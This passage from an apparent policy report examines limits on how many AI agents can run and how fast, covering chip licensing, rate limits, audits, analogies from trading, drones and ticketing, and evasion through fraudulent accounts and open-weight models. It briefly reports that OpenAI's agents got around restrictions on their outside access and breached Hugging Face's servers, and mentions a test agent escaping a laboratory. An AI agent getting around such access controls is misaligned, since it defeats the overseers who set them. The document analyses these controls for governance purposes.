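A limit built into chips could reach those owners too. *How to not build AGI* describes how a "governor", a party with the power to license chips, could do this. Under a *metered licence*, a chip may perform only a set amount of computing, measured in time, FLOP or possibly tokens, before it needs a new licence. An H100 at full speed performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A licence for that amount would let it run about 100 of the agents assumed here for an hour, and they would then stop unless the governor renewed the licence. Shorter licences would let the governor stop a chip sooner, because it only has to withhold the next one.

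The chapter also describes a speed limit on models. One way to impose it is to give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. This works best against large models, which have to run across many closely linked chips. A small model such as the one Wang and colleagues tested fits on a single H100, so a hundred chips could each run their own copies without any fast link between them. Limiting connections would therefore do little to reduce the number of small agents.

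Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, and that the governor would need only usage data, not access to the models. He concedes that the scheme would raise privacy objections, and that as chips get faster it would cover ever smaller clusters, perhaps even single chips.

A cap low enough to matter for volume, such as 1,000 agents or ten H100s, would from the start require the governor to license almost everyone who owns more than a few AI chips. A low limit would also slow medical research as much as fraud, because a chip has no way of detecting what a computation is for. Chips sold without the necessary features would remain outside the scheme until they wore out.

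### Receiving services

A service that receives agents' actions can refuse them regardless of which model is behind them. Its limits apply equally to an agent run by a provider's customer, an agent running on somebody's own chips and a test agent that has escaped from a laboratory. The service is also well placed to set how much each action counts toward a limit, because it has information on how many recipients a message has or whether a deleted file can be restored.

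A single service can monitor only its own visitors, so the operator in the table can stay at human speed on each of 10,000 services while taking 960,000 actions in total. To detect this, the services would have to pool their counts and recognise visitors from the same operator, perhaps by using the identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose.

Services also differ in how much reason they have to stop harmful agents. Hugging Face had a strong reason to stop agents that were breaking into its own servers. The operator of a mail server loses very little by delivering a fraudulent message, because the harm falls on the person who believes it. Other services, like the open-source project in AISI's tests, may depend on one person to refuse what agents send.

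### How well rate limits would hold up

Ansari's survey, dated September 2026, rates 20 ways of governing AI while it runs, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. It rates 15 as deployable, meaning only that commercial components for them are already in use. Of the other five, two need another two or three years of engineering, two need research, and one is speculative. Rate limiting is among the 15 because all four companies publish limits and refuse requests that exceed them. Ansari assesses separately how well each method would work against people who try to defeat it.

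The table shows his ratings for rate limiting and two mechanisms it depends on. Each cell gives the ratings against adversaries with low, medium and high resources, in that order.

| Mechanism | Against dishonest users | Against a dishonest company or state that runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limiting | Adequate, partial, partial | Adequate, partial, partial |
| Counting requests and tokens | Adequate, adequate, adequate | Inadequate, partial, inadequate |
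| Checking and tracing accounts | Adequate, partial, inadequate | Adequate, partial, inadequate |

Seventeen of the 20 mechanisms are inadequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because such a state can use its own computers and avoid the platforms where the controls operate. The other three are only partially adequate: rate limiting, proof from secure hardware that a particular model ran, and cryptographic signatures on the model's instructions to its tools.

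Ansari calls rate limiting a partial safeguard because the state would still have to go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That rating seems too high for agents, since a thousand of them need only ten H100 chips. A state with its own chips and a copy of a suitable model doesn't need a commercial platform.

The survey lists users who spread their queries over many accounts as a threat, but does not rate that tactic separately. The nearest evidence is its rating for checking and tracing accounts, which falls to inadequate against users with high resources. A limit for each customer can work no better than the provider's ability to tell customers apart. If identity checks fail against these users, the "partial" rating for that limit again looks generous.

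The ratings also have weaknesses. Ansari assigned them himself, and a second engineer independently checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were, including rate limiting, which both rated deployable now. Nobody rechecked the ratings of how well the mechanisms work against adversaries, and one of these is odd. Counting requests is rated inadequate against a dishonest company with few resources but partial against one with more, though the richer company would presumably be harder to control.

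Ansari classes rate limiting as a primary tool for national regulators, who can write it into law, and for cloud platforms, which operate the quotas. He gives it only a supporting role under an international agreement or voluntary industry rules. A national law would apply to foreign providers only if they sold into the country, and a voluntary rule covers only the companies that sign it.

### Developers' own agents

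Ansari marks rate limiting as "not applicable" to developers that misuse their own models, because his mechanisms take effect once a model is in service. But AI developers run very large numbers of agents themselves, as OpenAI did before the breach of Hugging Face. The provider and the customer are then the same company, which can raise its own limit at any time. No governor meters its chips, and a receiving service can count the agents' actions only after they reach the outside world.

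People who set limits often exempt themselves. GitHub limits how often each user may start an agent job, but by default the limit doesn't apply to anyone with permission to administer, maintain or change the project. Owners can remove this exemption. It is convenient for trusted staff, but at an AI company the same exemption would cover the company's own researchers, who start the biggest runs.

The law is of little help so far. The EU's AI Act does apply to systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari finds that the details of how its duties would apply to individual requests have not yet been worked out.

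Regular reports would at least let outsiders see how many agents a developer runs. Aguirre's proposal for quarterly reports of computing use would be a start, but an average over three months hides short bursts. Running 20,000 agents for five days would raise the quarterly average by only about 1,100 agents. A useful report would also have to include the largest number of agents running at once, the highest number of external actions in an hour, and every occasion when somebody raised a limit.

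An auditor could check some of these figures against each other. Multiplying the number of tokens that agents produced by the FLOP per token gives the computing they should have used, which the auditor could compare with the capacity shown in the developer's chip records. If a developer had 10,000 H100s, enough to run about a million agents of the size assumed here, and its log listed 20,000 agents, they would account for 2% of the capacity. The developer would have to show how it used the other 98%. Training and ordinary customers might explain most of it, so this check would catch a large hidden run more easily than a small one.

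To count actions, an auditor needs logs that the developer cannot secretly edit. Anthropic and Google already attach cryptographic signatures to some of their models' output, and Google's signatures cover the model's instructions to its tools. Ansari finds this kind of signing the hardest to defeat of all 20 mechanisms. But only the provider can currently verify the signatures, so they do not help an outsider who suspects the provider. He estimates that secure hardware that proves which model ran is two to three years from general use with commercial models.

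Reports and audits come after the event, and the breach of Hugging Face was over in five days. To stop a run in progress, someone outside the company would need live access to the count and the authority to end it. Licensed chips would provide both, since a developer would have to keep asking the governor for permission.

A cheaper method is to put a gateway between the agents and all outside systems. GitHub's agents can only read by default, and a separate component checks, records and limits whatever they try to write. A developer could give an outside monitor access to the gateway's records without revealing the model or the research. The monitor would also have to test whether agents can get around the gateway, because OpenAI had already restricted its agents' outside access in July, and they found a way through.

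## What have limits on numbers and speed achieved in other fields?

No law yet caps the number or speed of AI agents, so the best evidence on how well such a cap would work comes from other fields. Regulators and companies have limited how often people can guess a password, how fast they can send orders to a stock exchange, how many drones or driverless cars they can run, and how many concert tickets they can buy.

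### Password guesses

Limiting the number of guesses can make a weak secret, such as a six-digit code, usable. The code has a million possible values, so an attacker who can try them all is certain to get in. If the website stops accepting guesses after 100 failures, the attacker's chance is 1 in 10,000.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for logging in to government systems, require services to limit failed attempts. ARIN, which allocates internet addresses in North America, was locking accounts after five failures. Five guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 200,000 chance of success, but so low a limit also lets a stranger lock the owner out by deliberately typing five wrong passwords. In ARIN's *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020), an anonymous user cited NIST's upper limit of 100 and suggested longer waits after each failure, or a puzzle that is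 hard for software to solve.

A limit on guesses protects less well when people choose their own passwords. If 3% of users picked one of the hundred most popular passwords, 100 guesses per account would open 3% of accounts. NIST therefore tells services to refuse common passwords. It says the list only has to cover what an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit, and that a much longer list adds little.

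A limit on the rate of attempts protects less than a limit on their total number. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a security checklist for software developers, allows at most 100 failed attempts an hour on one account. At that rate, an attacker can try a million possible codes in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. The hourly limit is enough only if the owner changes the code or somebody notices the attack before then.

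Both limits apply to each account separately. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at each of 10,000 accounts with six-digit codes will open one on average, and has a 63% chance of opening at least one. Thieves with lists of stolen passwords also spread their attempts across many accounts, trying each password on the account it probably belongs to. For this reason, *Rate Limiting*, a glossary entry on login security, recommends extra limits by network address, location and device.

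This protection disappears if the attacker steals the website's password file. Websites normally store passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can directly reverse, but the thief can scramble guesses and compare the results with the file. This happens on a private computer, so the website cannot count the guesses. NIST acknowledges that passwords must be considerably longer to survive offline guessing than to survive limited guessing online.

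The gap depends on how much computing each guess takes. The table uses assumed rates of 10,000 guesses a second if the website scrambled passwords with a deliberately slow method and 100 billion if it used a fast one.

| Secret | 100 guesses online | Offline, slow scrambling | Offline, fast scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 1 in 10,000 chance | All values in 100 seconds | All values almost at once |
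| Eight random keyboard characters | 1 in 66 trillion chance | All values in 21,000 years | All values in 18 hours |

AI agents' work divides in a similar way. An agent that sends fraudulent messages has to try them on real people, and a mail server can count the attempts. An agent looking for a flaw in a web browser can install the browser on its operator's own machine and attack it there thousands of times. Only the attack that works then leaves the machine, and it would use up just one action under a cap on external actions. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, no provider counts the failed attempts either.

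### Orders on a stock exchange

Trading programs can send orders much faster than people can. In February 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, issued *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a set of rules for private investors who use such programs. Brokers and exchanges were to choose a threshold for order speed in consultation with SEBI, and the National Stock Exchange set it at 10 orders a second. An investor who wants to exceed that rate has to register the program with the exchange through a broker, as Tiwari reported in *Business Standard*.

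According to *NSE's New Retail Algo Trading Rules*, a guide from the Indian broker Kotak Neo, brokers must reject orders above the limit, which applies separately on each exchange. Slower programs need no registration of their own, but their orders carry a generic identifier. Investors must connect from a fixed internet address. According to the text of the circular on TaxTMI, an investor may share a registered program with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents but no one else, so one person cannot register a fast program and rent it to thousands.

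India's threshold of ten orders a second is far above human speed. Share trading there lasts six and a quarter hours a day, so an investor who stayed at the threshold could send 225,000 orders a day to one exchange. Investors who exceed the threshold have to register, but those with a good reason to trade faster can still do so.

The European Union's trading rules, which took effect in 2018, treat speed in a similar way. A firm counts as a high-frequency trader, and needs authorisation, if its systems meet certain conditions and it averages at least two messages a second on one security or four a second across a trading venue. The rules also require exchanges to limit how many orders a firm sends for each trade it completes, to prevent disorderly markets. The ratio is

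(number of orders / number of trades) − 1

so a firm that sends 1,000 orders and completes 100 trades has a ratio of 9. A firm a hundred times larger, with 100,000 orders and 10,000 trades, has the same ratio. This kind of limit restrains firms whose orders mostly come to nothing, however large or small they are. A firm could lower its ratio by making many tiny trades, but exchanges also calculate it by the volume of shares, which tiny trades barely change.

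In some cases, a limit on the share of actions that fail might suit AI agents better than a flat cap. An agent that guesses passwords fails almost every time, and most of the recorded actions in the attack on Hugging Face also failed. A customer service agent mostly succeeds, however many tickets it handles. But somebody would have to define success, and an operator could add easy actions to lower the failure rate.

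The best-known high-speed trading accident happened at Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, and the eighth still ran old code. While processing 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. It later paid a $12 million penalty for breaking a 2010 rule that requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market.

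Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second. With a limit of ten a second, it would have made 27,000 in the same 45 minutes, less than 1% of the actual number. If losses had shrunk in proportion, they would have been about $3 million. As with Anthropic's clean-up agent, a crude speed limit would have prevented most of the damage.

Knight already had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but it had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its systems had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

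### Drones

Since 2016, US rules for small commercial drones have barred a pilot from flying more than one at a time. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* reproduces the rule and Federal Aviation Administration guidance that holds the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, like the pilot of a crewed plane. The rule limits the number of drones because a person's attention is limited.

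Under a rule that limits each pilot to one drone at a time, a company that wants 1,000 drones in the air needs 1,000 pilots. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require one supervisor for each instance. Operators would again have to recruit and pay people, which would remove much of the reason for using agents.

The FAA made exceptions from the start. Next TV's *Intel Opens Some Cover for Drone Operators* reports that the agency granted more than 70 waivers along with the new rules, mostly for flying at night. One let Intel use a single pilot to fly several drones in its light shows. According to the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers Issued*, the agency published a rule in January 2021 that allowed night flights without a waiver under set conditions, and cancelled all the old night waivers that May.

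A proposal of August 2025 would replace the waivers for flying drones beyond the pilot's sight. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2025), a company with a simple permit could use up to 100 drones for package delivery, or 25 for agriculture, surveying or civic work such as public safety. To run a larger fleet, it would need a certificate, which involves closer review, a safety management system and a training programme.

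The FAA's proposed caps would limit the number of drones in a fleet but not how many deliveries each drone makes. In October 2025, the delivery company Wing reported more than 110,000 US deliveries in the previous 90 days (Nagle 2025, *A rule for the future*). That is about 1,200 a day, which 100 drones could in principle handle by making 12 deliveries each. The proposal would partly address this by requiring operators to give the FAA an estimate of their daily flights and get approval for the area where they fly (FAA, *BVLOS Fact Sheet*).

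Drone companies disagreed about whether rules should depend on fleet size. Wing supported rules that become stricter with fleet size, weight and the number of people below. UAS Vision's *Amazon Comments on Proposed FAA Drone Regulations* reports that Amazon wanted the stricter certificate for every delivery company, regardless of fleet size, because a package flown to someone's home carries the same kind of risk whoever sends it. The stricter rules might also suit a large company, which can more easily afford to meet them. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) records complaints that even the FAA proposal's general requirements would burden small operators and public safety agencies most.

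Some drone operators already had more freedom than the proposed caps would allow. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* notes that waivers for public safety agencies set no limit on fleet size. The head of a drone trade group told Commercial UAV News that the vast majority of its members could not continue their current work under the proposal. Most of that difficulty came from other provisions, but operators who have run large fleets for years are likely to resist a late cap, as are companies that already run thousands of AI agents.

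Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the final rule was still under federal review and due that month. The fleet caps therefore remain a proposal, and there is no evidence yet on how well they work.

The FAA can count drones because owners register them and most drones have to broadcast an identifier, which an FAA spokesperson compared to a digital licence plate. The Western Journal's *You Could See Drones Buzzing All Over the Country* quotes an aviation professor's figure of 837,513 registered drones. A rule-breaker can leave a drone unregistered or switch off the broadcast, but people can still see it. NBAA (2025), a trade association for business aviation, called a proposed requirement for a separate registration number on each drone "untenable". Some companies register thousands at once and replace them often, and the supply of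 numbers is finite. Agent instances may exist for only a few seconds, so registering each one would be much harder.

### Driverless cars

US cars have to meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt up to 2,500 cars per manufacturer in any 12 months. One purpose of the exemptions is to let manufacturers test new safety features on the road, and the cap limits how many people an unproven design can affect.

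In July 2026, NHTSA gave its first commercial exemption for robotaxis to Zoox. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) says the exemption covers eight safety standards and lets NHTSA widen the terms as the technology matures. Zoox still needs permission from each state that requires it.

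Supporters of driverless cars have tried for years to raise the cap. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised it to 25,000 in the first year and 100,000 by the third, but the Senate never passed its own version. In July 2026, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, again asked Congress to lift what he called "restrictive deployment caps".

The cap has lost much of its effect even though the number has not changed. Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, uses cars with steering wheels and pedals. These cars meet federal standards, so they need no exemption and do not count towards the 2,500. The government is also rewriting the standards. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, and Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*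 describes a similar one for manual lighting controls. Each change would remove one reason a driverless car needs an exemption, and once a car needs none, its maker can build as many as it likes. A cap on AI agents would have the same weakness if it applied only to agents that fail some other test.

California has also limited driverless cars, and it acted much more quickly. In August 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The next day, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, and Cruise agreed. Six weeks later, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's permits that month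 and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

Halving the fleet could halve the expected number of accidents, but each remaining car still had the same faults. At best, the smaller fleet gave the investigators more time. The cap was easy to enforce because the state issued the permits and the company's cars were few and easy to see. In July 2026, NHTSA was still warning developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

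Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026) describes a Washington, D.C., bill that would cap driverless vehicles from the start, allowing at most 800 across all operators. Its sponsor wants to avoid repeating the city's experience with Uber and Lyft, which he says entered the market without any regulations. An operator could not avoid the cap by setting up a second company, because both companies' cars would count toward the same 800.

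### Concert tickets

Ticket sellers often limit each buyer to a few seats so that resellers can't buy up the tickets to a popular show. The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around the technical measures that enforce such limits at venues that hold more than 200 people. The sellers set and apply the limits, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state can sue people who evade them.

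In January 2021, in its first cases under the BOTS Act, the FTC accused three New York ticket brokers of buying tickets with automated software and hundreds of accounts and credit cards, some in the names of relatives and invented people. The penalties came to more than $31 million, but the brokers paid only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest.

The FTC's August 2025 complaint against Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, shows how account splitting works. The FTC alleges that the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas, an average of 5.6 per account when the limit was six. A seller looking at any single account would have found nothing wrong. The FTC also alleges that the company bought at least 379,776 tickets over about 14 months. Key Investment Group had already sued the FTC, arguing that the law did not apply to the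 way it bought tickets.

A month later the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits. According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. Ticketmaster earns fees on the first sale and again if the broker resells through its site, so a strict limit would cost it money. Live Nation disputes the allegations. Whatever the court decides, a company that profits from volume has a conflict of interest in policing it, and model providers that charge by the token have a similar one.

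### What differs for software agents

Limits have held best where each additional unit is expensive or where an authority can count every unit. The table compares the five fields with AI agents on both points.

| Field | What one more unit takes | Who can count them all |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | A vehicle with an identification number | Federal and state regulators |
| Drones | An aircraft and a registration | The FAA |
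| Share orders | A fraction of a second, through a verified investor's account | The exchange |
| Tickets | Another account and a payment card | The seller, if it can link the accounts |
| Password guesses | A fraction of a second of computing | The website, unless the thief has the file |
| Agent instances | About a hundredth of an H100 chip | The provider, or nobody outside if the operator owns the chips |

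An exchange can enforce a limit of ten orders per second because every order must reach it before becoming a trade. But no single service receives all the actions of AI agents. Their situation is closest to that of ticket buyers, who can pass as several people by opening several accounts.

Several of the limits were provisional. The FAA first allowed night drone flights only by waiver, then made them routine, and it now proposes to let companies run 100 drones on a simple permit. NHTSA can widen Zoox's terms as the company's technology matures. India's exchange can revise the threshold of 10 orders a second, according to Wealthy, an Indian investment firm. The FAA also collected evidence as it went. The first phase of one of its drone test programmes recorded more than 70,000 flights, over 48,000 of them beyond the operator's sight, before the agency decided to expand the programme.

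The exemption cap for driverless cars is still 2,500 because Congress wrote it into law and only Congress can raise it. California could cut Cruise's fleet in a day because its Department of Motor Vehicles controlled the permits. AI agents change so fast that a limit an agency can adjust seems much better than one fixed in a statute.

Agencies can also be slow. The FAA took more than four years to turn its night waivers into a rule, and India postponed its threshold from April 2025 to May, then August, then October. SEBI attributed the last delay to requests from brokers and companies that sell trading programs.

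## Can the limits be escaped by splitting accounts or running open-weight models?

An operator who wants more agents than a per-customer limit allows can divide the work among many accounts. If the limit exists only at the model provider, the operator can instead run an open-weight model on its own or rented chips. How much either method matters depends on what the operator still has to pay for and what other people can still observe.

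### More than 20,000 accounts

If each account may take *L* actions a day, an operator with *k* accounts can take *k* × *L*, unless the provider works out that one operator holds them all. If the limit were 96 actions a day, the pace of the person at a desk, the 960,000 actions in the earlier example would take 10,000 accounts. Ticket brokers have held thousands of accounts, and some users of AI models have held more.

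According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Their aim was *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell access to models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. At 96 actions a day each, 20,000 accounts could take 1.9 million actions a day, twice the total in the example.

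A limit at human speed would have held back few of the accounts, which averaged about 690 exchanges each over the whole period. At 480 requests a day, the figure used earlier for one person's output, that would take about a day and a half. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so each averaged at least 3,400 exchanges, or about a week's work under the same limit.

Anthropic accused Moonshot again in September, this time of secretly passing its own customers' questions to Claude. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and nearly 300,000 relayed requests in one ten-day stretch. That is about six requests per account per day, fewer than many people send a chatbot in a morning. Even if all of Moonshot's more than 23 million exchanges from May to July had gone through those 5,380 accounts, each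 would have averaged only about 46 a day, a tenth of the human-speed limit.

These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. Just Security reports that OpenAI has also complained, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

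### Linking the accounts

Anthropic found the campaigns by linking accounts, and a provider enforcing a volume limit would have to do the same. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. In other cases, Anthropic relied on network addresses and request metadata. Once a provider has linked a group of accounts, it can apply one limit to the whole group.

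Linking accounts to one operator is harder when the accounts differ, as Moonshot's did. Proxy services also mix the traffic of unrelated customers, so an operator's requests may be spread across many accounts that it shares with other operators. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Distillation may also be easier to spot than other misuse. The developers sent tens of thousands of variations on similar prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Agents that send fraudulent messages in bulk would probably look repetitive too, but a group breaking into 30 different organisations would not.

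A cap still has some effect when operators evade it, because they have to pay for more accounts. If an account costs *c* to set up and lasts *D* days before the provider bans it, evasion adds

c / (L × D)

to the price of each action. Suppose an account costs $10, which is an invented figure. With a cap of 96 actions a day and a ban after 30 days, the extra cost is about a third of a cent per action, or $35 for 10,000 actions. If the ban comes after one day, the extra cost is about 10 cents per action, or roughly $1,040 for 10,000. A fraudster who finds one victim in 10,000 attempts would hardly notice the $35 but might give up over the $1,040.

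In this formula, halving the time to a ban does as much as halving the cap, and it doesn't slow down honest customers if the bans are accurate. A low cap also makes evasion easier to spot in one way, because operators need more accounts. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CNBC that one warning sign is a very large number of new accounts appearing at once. Another is an account that sends thousands of questions instead of a few dozen, but operators who stay under a low cap don't show that sign. Klein doubts that Anthropic can stop the practice completely but thinks slowing it down is worthwhile.

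### What identity checks would add

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, because each one needs a different person or a convincing fake identity. If the checks work perfectly, an operator who needs 10,000 verified accounts has to find 10,000 people.

However, someone who can cheaply make many attempts can also beat an identity check. If the check catches 90% of false applications, 100,000 false applications still produce 10,000 accounts. Veriff (2026), which sells identity checks, found that 62% of the identities it declined for possible fraud reappeared at the same business within an hour. That figure counts new attempts, not successes, but it suggests that identity checks need a limit on attempts. Among identities that reappeared within a year of being declined, 45% did so at another business in the same industry. AI companies would therefore have to tell each other whom they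 had refused. Anthropic says it already shares technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities.

Stolen documents are also a problem, since 31% of the documents Veriff classed as fraudulent came from a real person's authentic ID. Verified accounts can also change hands later. Criminals sell hijacked accounts for AI services, according to the CNBC report. In Biometric Update's *Facephi launches continuous identity intelligence platform to combat fraud*, the head of a biometrics company says banks can now tell who opens an account but struggle to tell who is operating it.

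The checks would also burden honest users. In 2026, Veriff's customers flagged about 3.7% of attempts as potentially fraudulent. At that rate, a provider that checked ten million people would have 370,000 cases to examine, some of them involving honest users. The documents it stored would also attract thieves. Geudens (2026), in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, makes this objection to compulsory identity checks in general, citing a theft in Belgium in which an attacker reached the personal data of about 1.2 million people through one server belonging to a contractor for municipal recycling centres.

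A provider could reduce these costs by checking only customers who want to run many agents. But if anyone could make 480 requests a day without a check, 20,000 unchecked accounts could still take 1.9 million external actions a day. Lowering the allowance to ten requests a day would cut that to 40,000, but it would require checks on many people who only want to chat.

Anthropic chose a narrower approach. It strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often.

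Better account checks might also slow the spread of capable open-weight models. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their models, and Klein says that Moonshot used Claude without permission to develop Kimi K3, its strongest model. If he is right, Moonshot used accounts that got around Anthropic's restrictions to improve a model that anyone can run without an account.

### What a thousand agents cost without a provider

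Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model or ban anyone from using it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that this loss is permanent, since anyone can copy the model and run it on a private system. For the same reason, the developer can't enforce a limit on requests. The operator still needs chips, though, and their cost can be estimated.

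Wang and colleagues ran their small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Each group of four chips served about ten agents, so 1,000 agents would need about 400 chips. The researchers priced each chip at $4.54 an hour, so 1,000 agents would cost about $1,816 an hour, or $1.82 each.

The earlier figure of ten H100s was a theoretical minimum, whereas Wang and colleagues kept enough capacity that their agents never had to queue. Agents that spend most of their time waiting for email replies would need fewer than 400 chips, but 400 is a better guide for agents that work without a break.

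| Agents | H200 chips | Rent per hour | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | $36 | $872 |
| 100 | 40 | $182 | $4,358 |
| 1,000 | 400 | $1,816 | $43,584 |
| 20,000 | 8,000 | $36,320 | $871,680 |

Instead of renting chips, a user can buy access to an open-weight model by the token from a company that runs it. At the token prices that Wang and colleagues list, a 12-hour run would cost $4 to $29 per agent, so 1,000 agents would cost about $330 to $2,400 an hour.

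Those costs are high enough to stop some kinds of fraud. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents take 960,000 external actions in eight hours. The chips would cost about $14,500, or 1.5 cents per action. If one action in 10,000 finds a victim, the operator gets 96 victims at about $151 each. Fraud that takes $1,000 from each victim would still be very profitable, but fraud that takes $100 would lose money.

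The costs hardly matter to someone who needs only one success. Running 20 agents for 12 hours would cost about $436 and provide most of the gain from running 100.

Ord expects hardware to matter more if AI improves mainly by computing for longer on each task. The user of an open-weight model would then have to pay for that computation, which would make published weights less useful and less dangerous. Ord argues that the same applies to stolen weights, because the thief would still have to run them. A shortage of computing capacity could strengthen this effect for a while. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which would tend to raise hardware rents.

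But judging by the prices AISI paid or estimated, open models don't seem expensive to run. An attempt at its simulated corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with DeepSeek's model would cost about as much as 14 with Opus.

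### Small models on ordinary computers

Some models are small enough to run without data-centre chips. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 4 to 8 gigabytes, depending on compression, and fit in the memory of many laptops. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters from July 2023 solved 15% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and one with 8 billion from May 2026 solved 93%.

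Solving arithmetic problems is weak evidence that a model can work as an agent for hours, and RedMonk considers the test too easy to be of much use today. An ordinary computer would also run only one or a few agents at a useful speed, so a thousand agents would need hundreds of machines. That is an obstacle for most people, but not for a company with a large office or for criminals who control networks of infected computers.

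This hardware obstacle will probably shrink. If agents became 2.5 times more efficient each year, the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, running 1,000 of them would take 160 chips after one year and about four after five years.

### How far behind open models are

A provider's limits can still restrict the use of skills that no open-weight model has yet. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025.

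Open-weight models also trail closed ones in cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated corporate network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and stalled around step 11 of 32. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance.

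Other evidence suggests a longer lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, which was released after AISI's July analysis. The test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but did far worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

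Whichever estimate is right, a provider's limit on a new skill protects people for roughly four months to a year. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and a volume limit could make that time safer.

Volume limits are mainly meant for large numbers of modestly skilled agents, which open-weight models can already supply. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud to surveillance. Only one incident, a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Those models may have been harder to access, but the people in the other cases evidently found weaker ones worth using.

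### Cloud companies and receiving services

A cloud company can limit how many chips a customer rents, whatever model the customer runs. This kind of limit looks more practical with the measured figure of 400 H200s than with the minimum of ten, because the larger order is much easier to notice. A rule requiring approval for more than 40 chips would apply to anyone who wanted over 100 busy agents of this size.

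The rule's weakness is that the 400 chips don't need to be in one place. In the setup of Wang and colleagues, they would form 100 separate groups of four, and agents working independently don't need the groups to communicate. An operator could rent 40 chips from each of ten companies and stay within the rule. Ord notes that inference is much easier than training to spread across locations, and therefore harder for governments to track. Four hundred privately owned chips would draw about 400 kilowatts at the power per chip assumed earlier, one twenty-fifth of the level at which satellites reliably detect a data centre.

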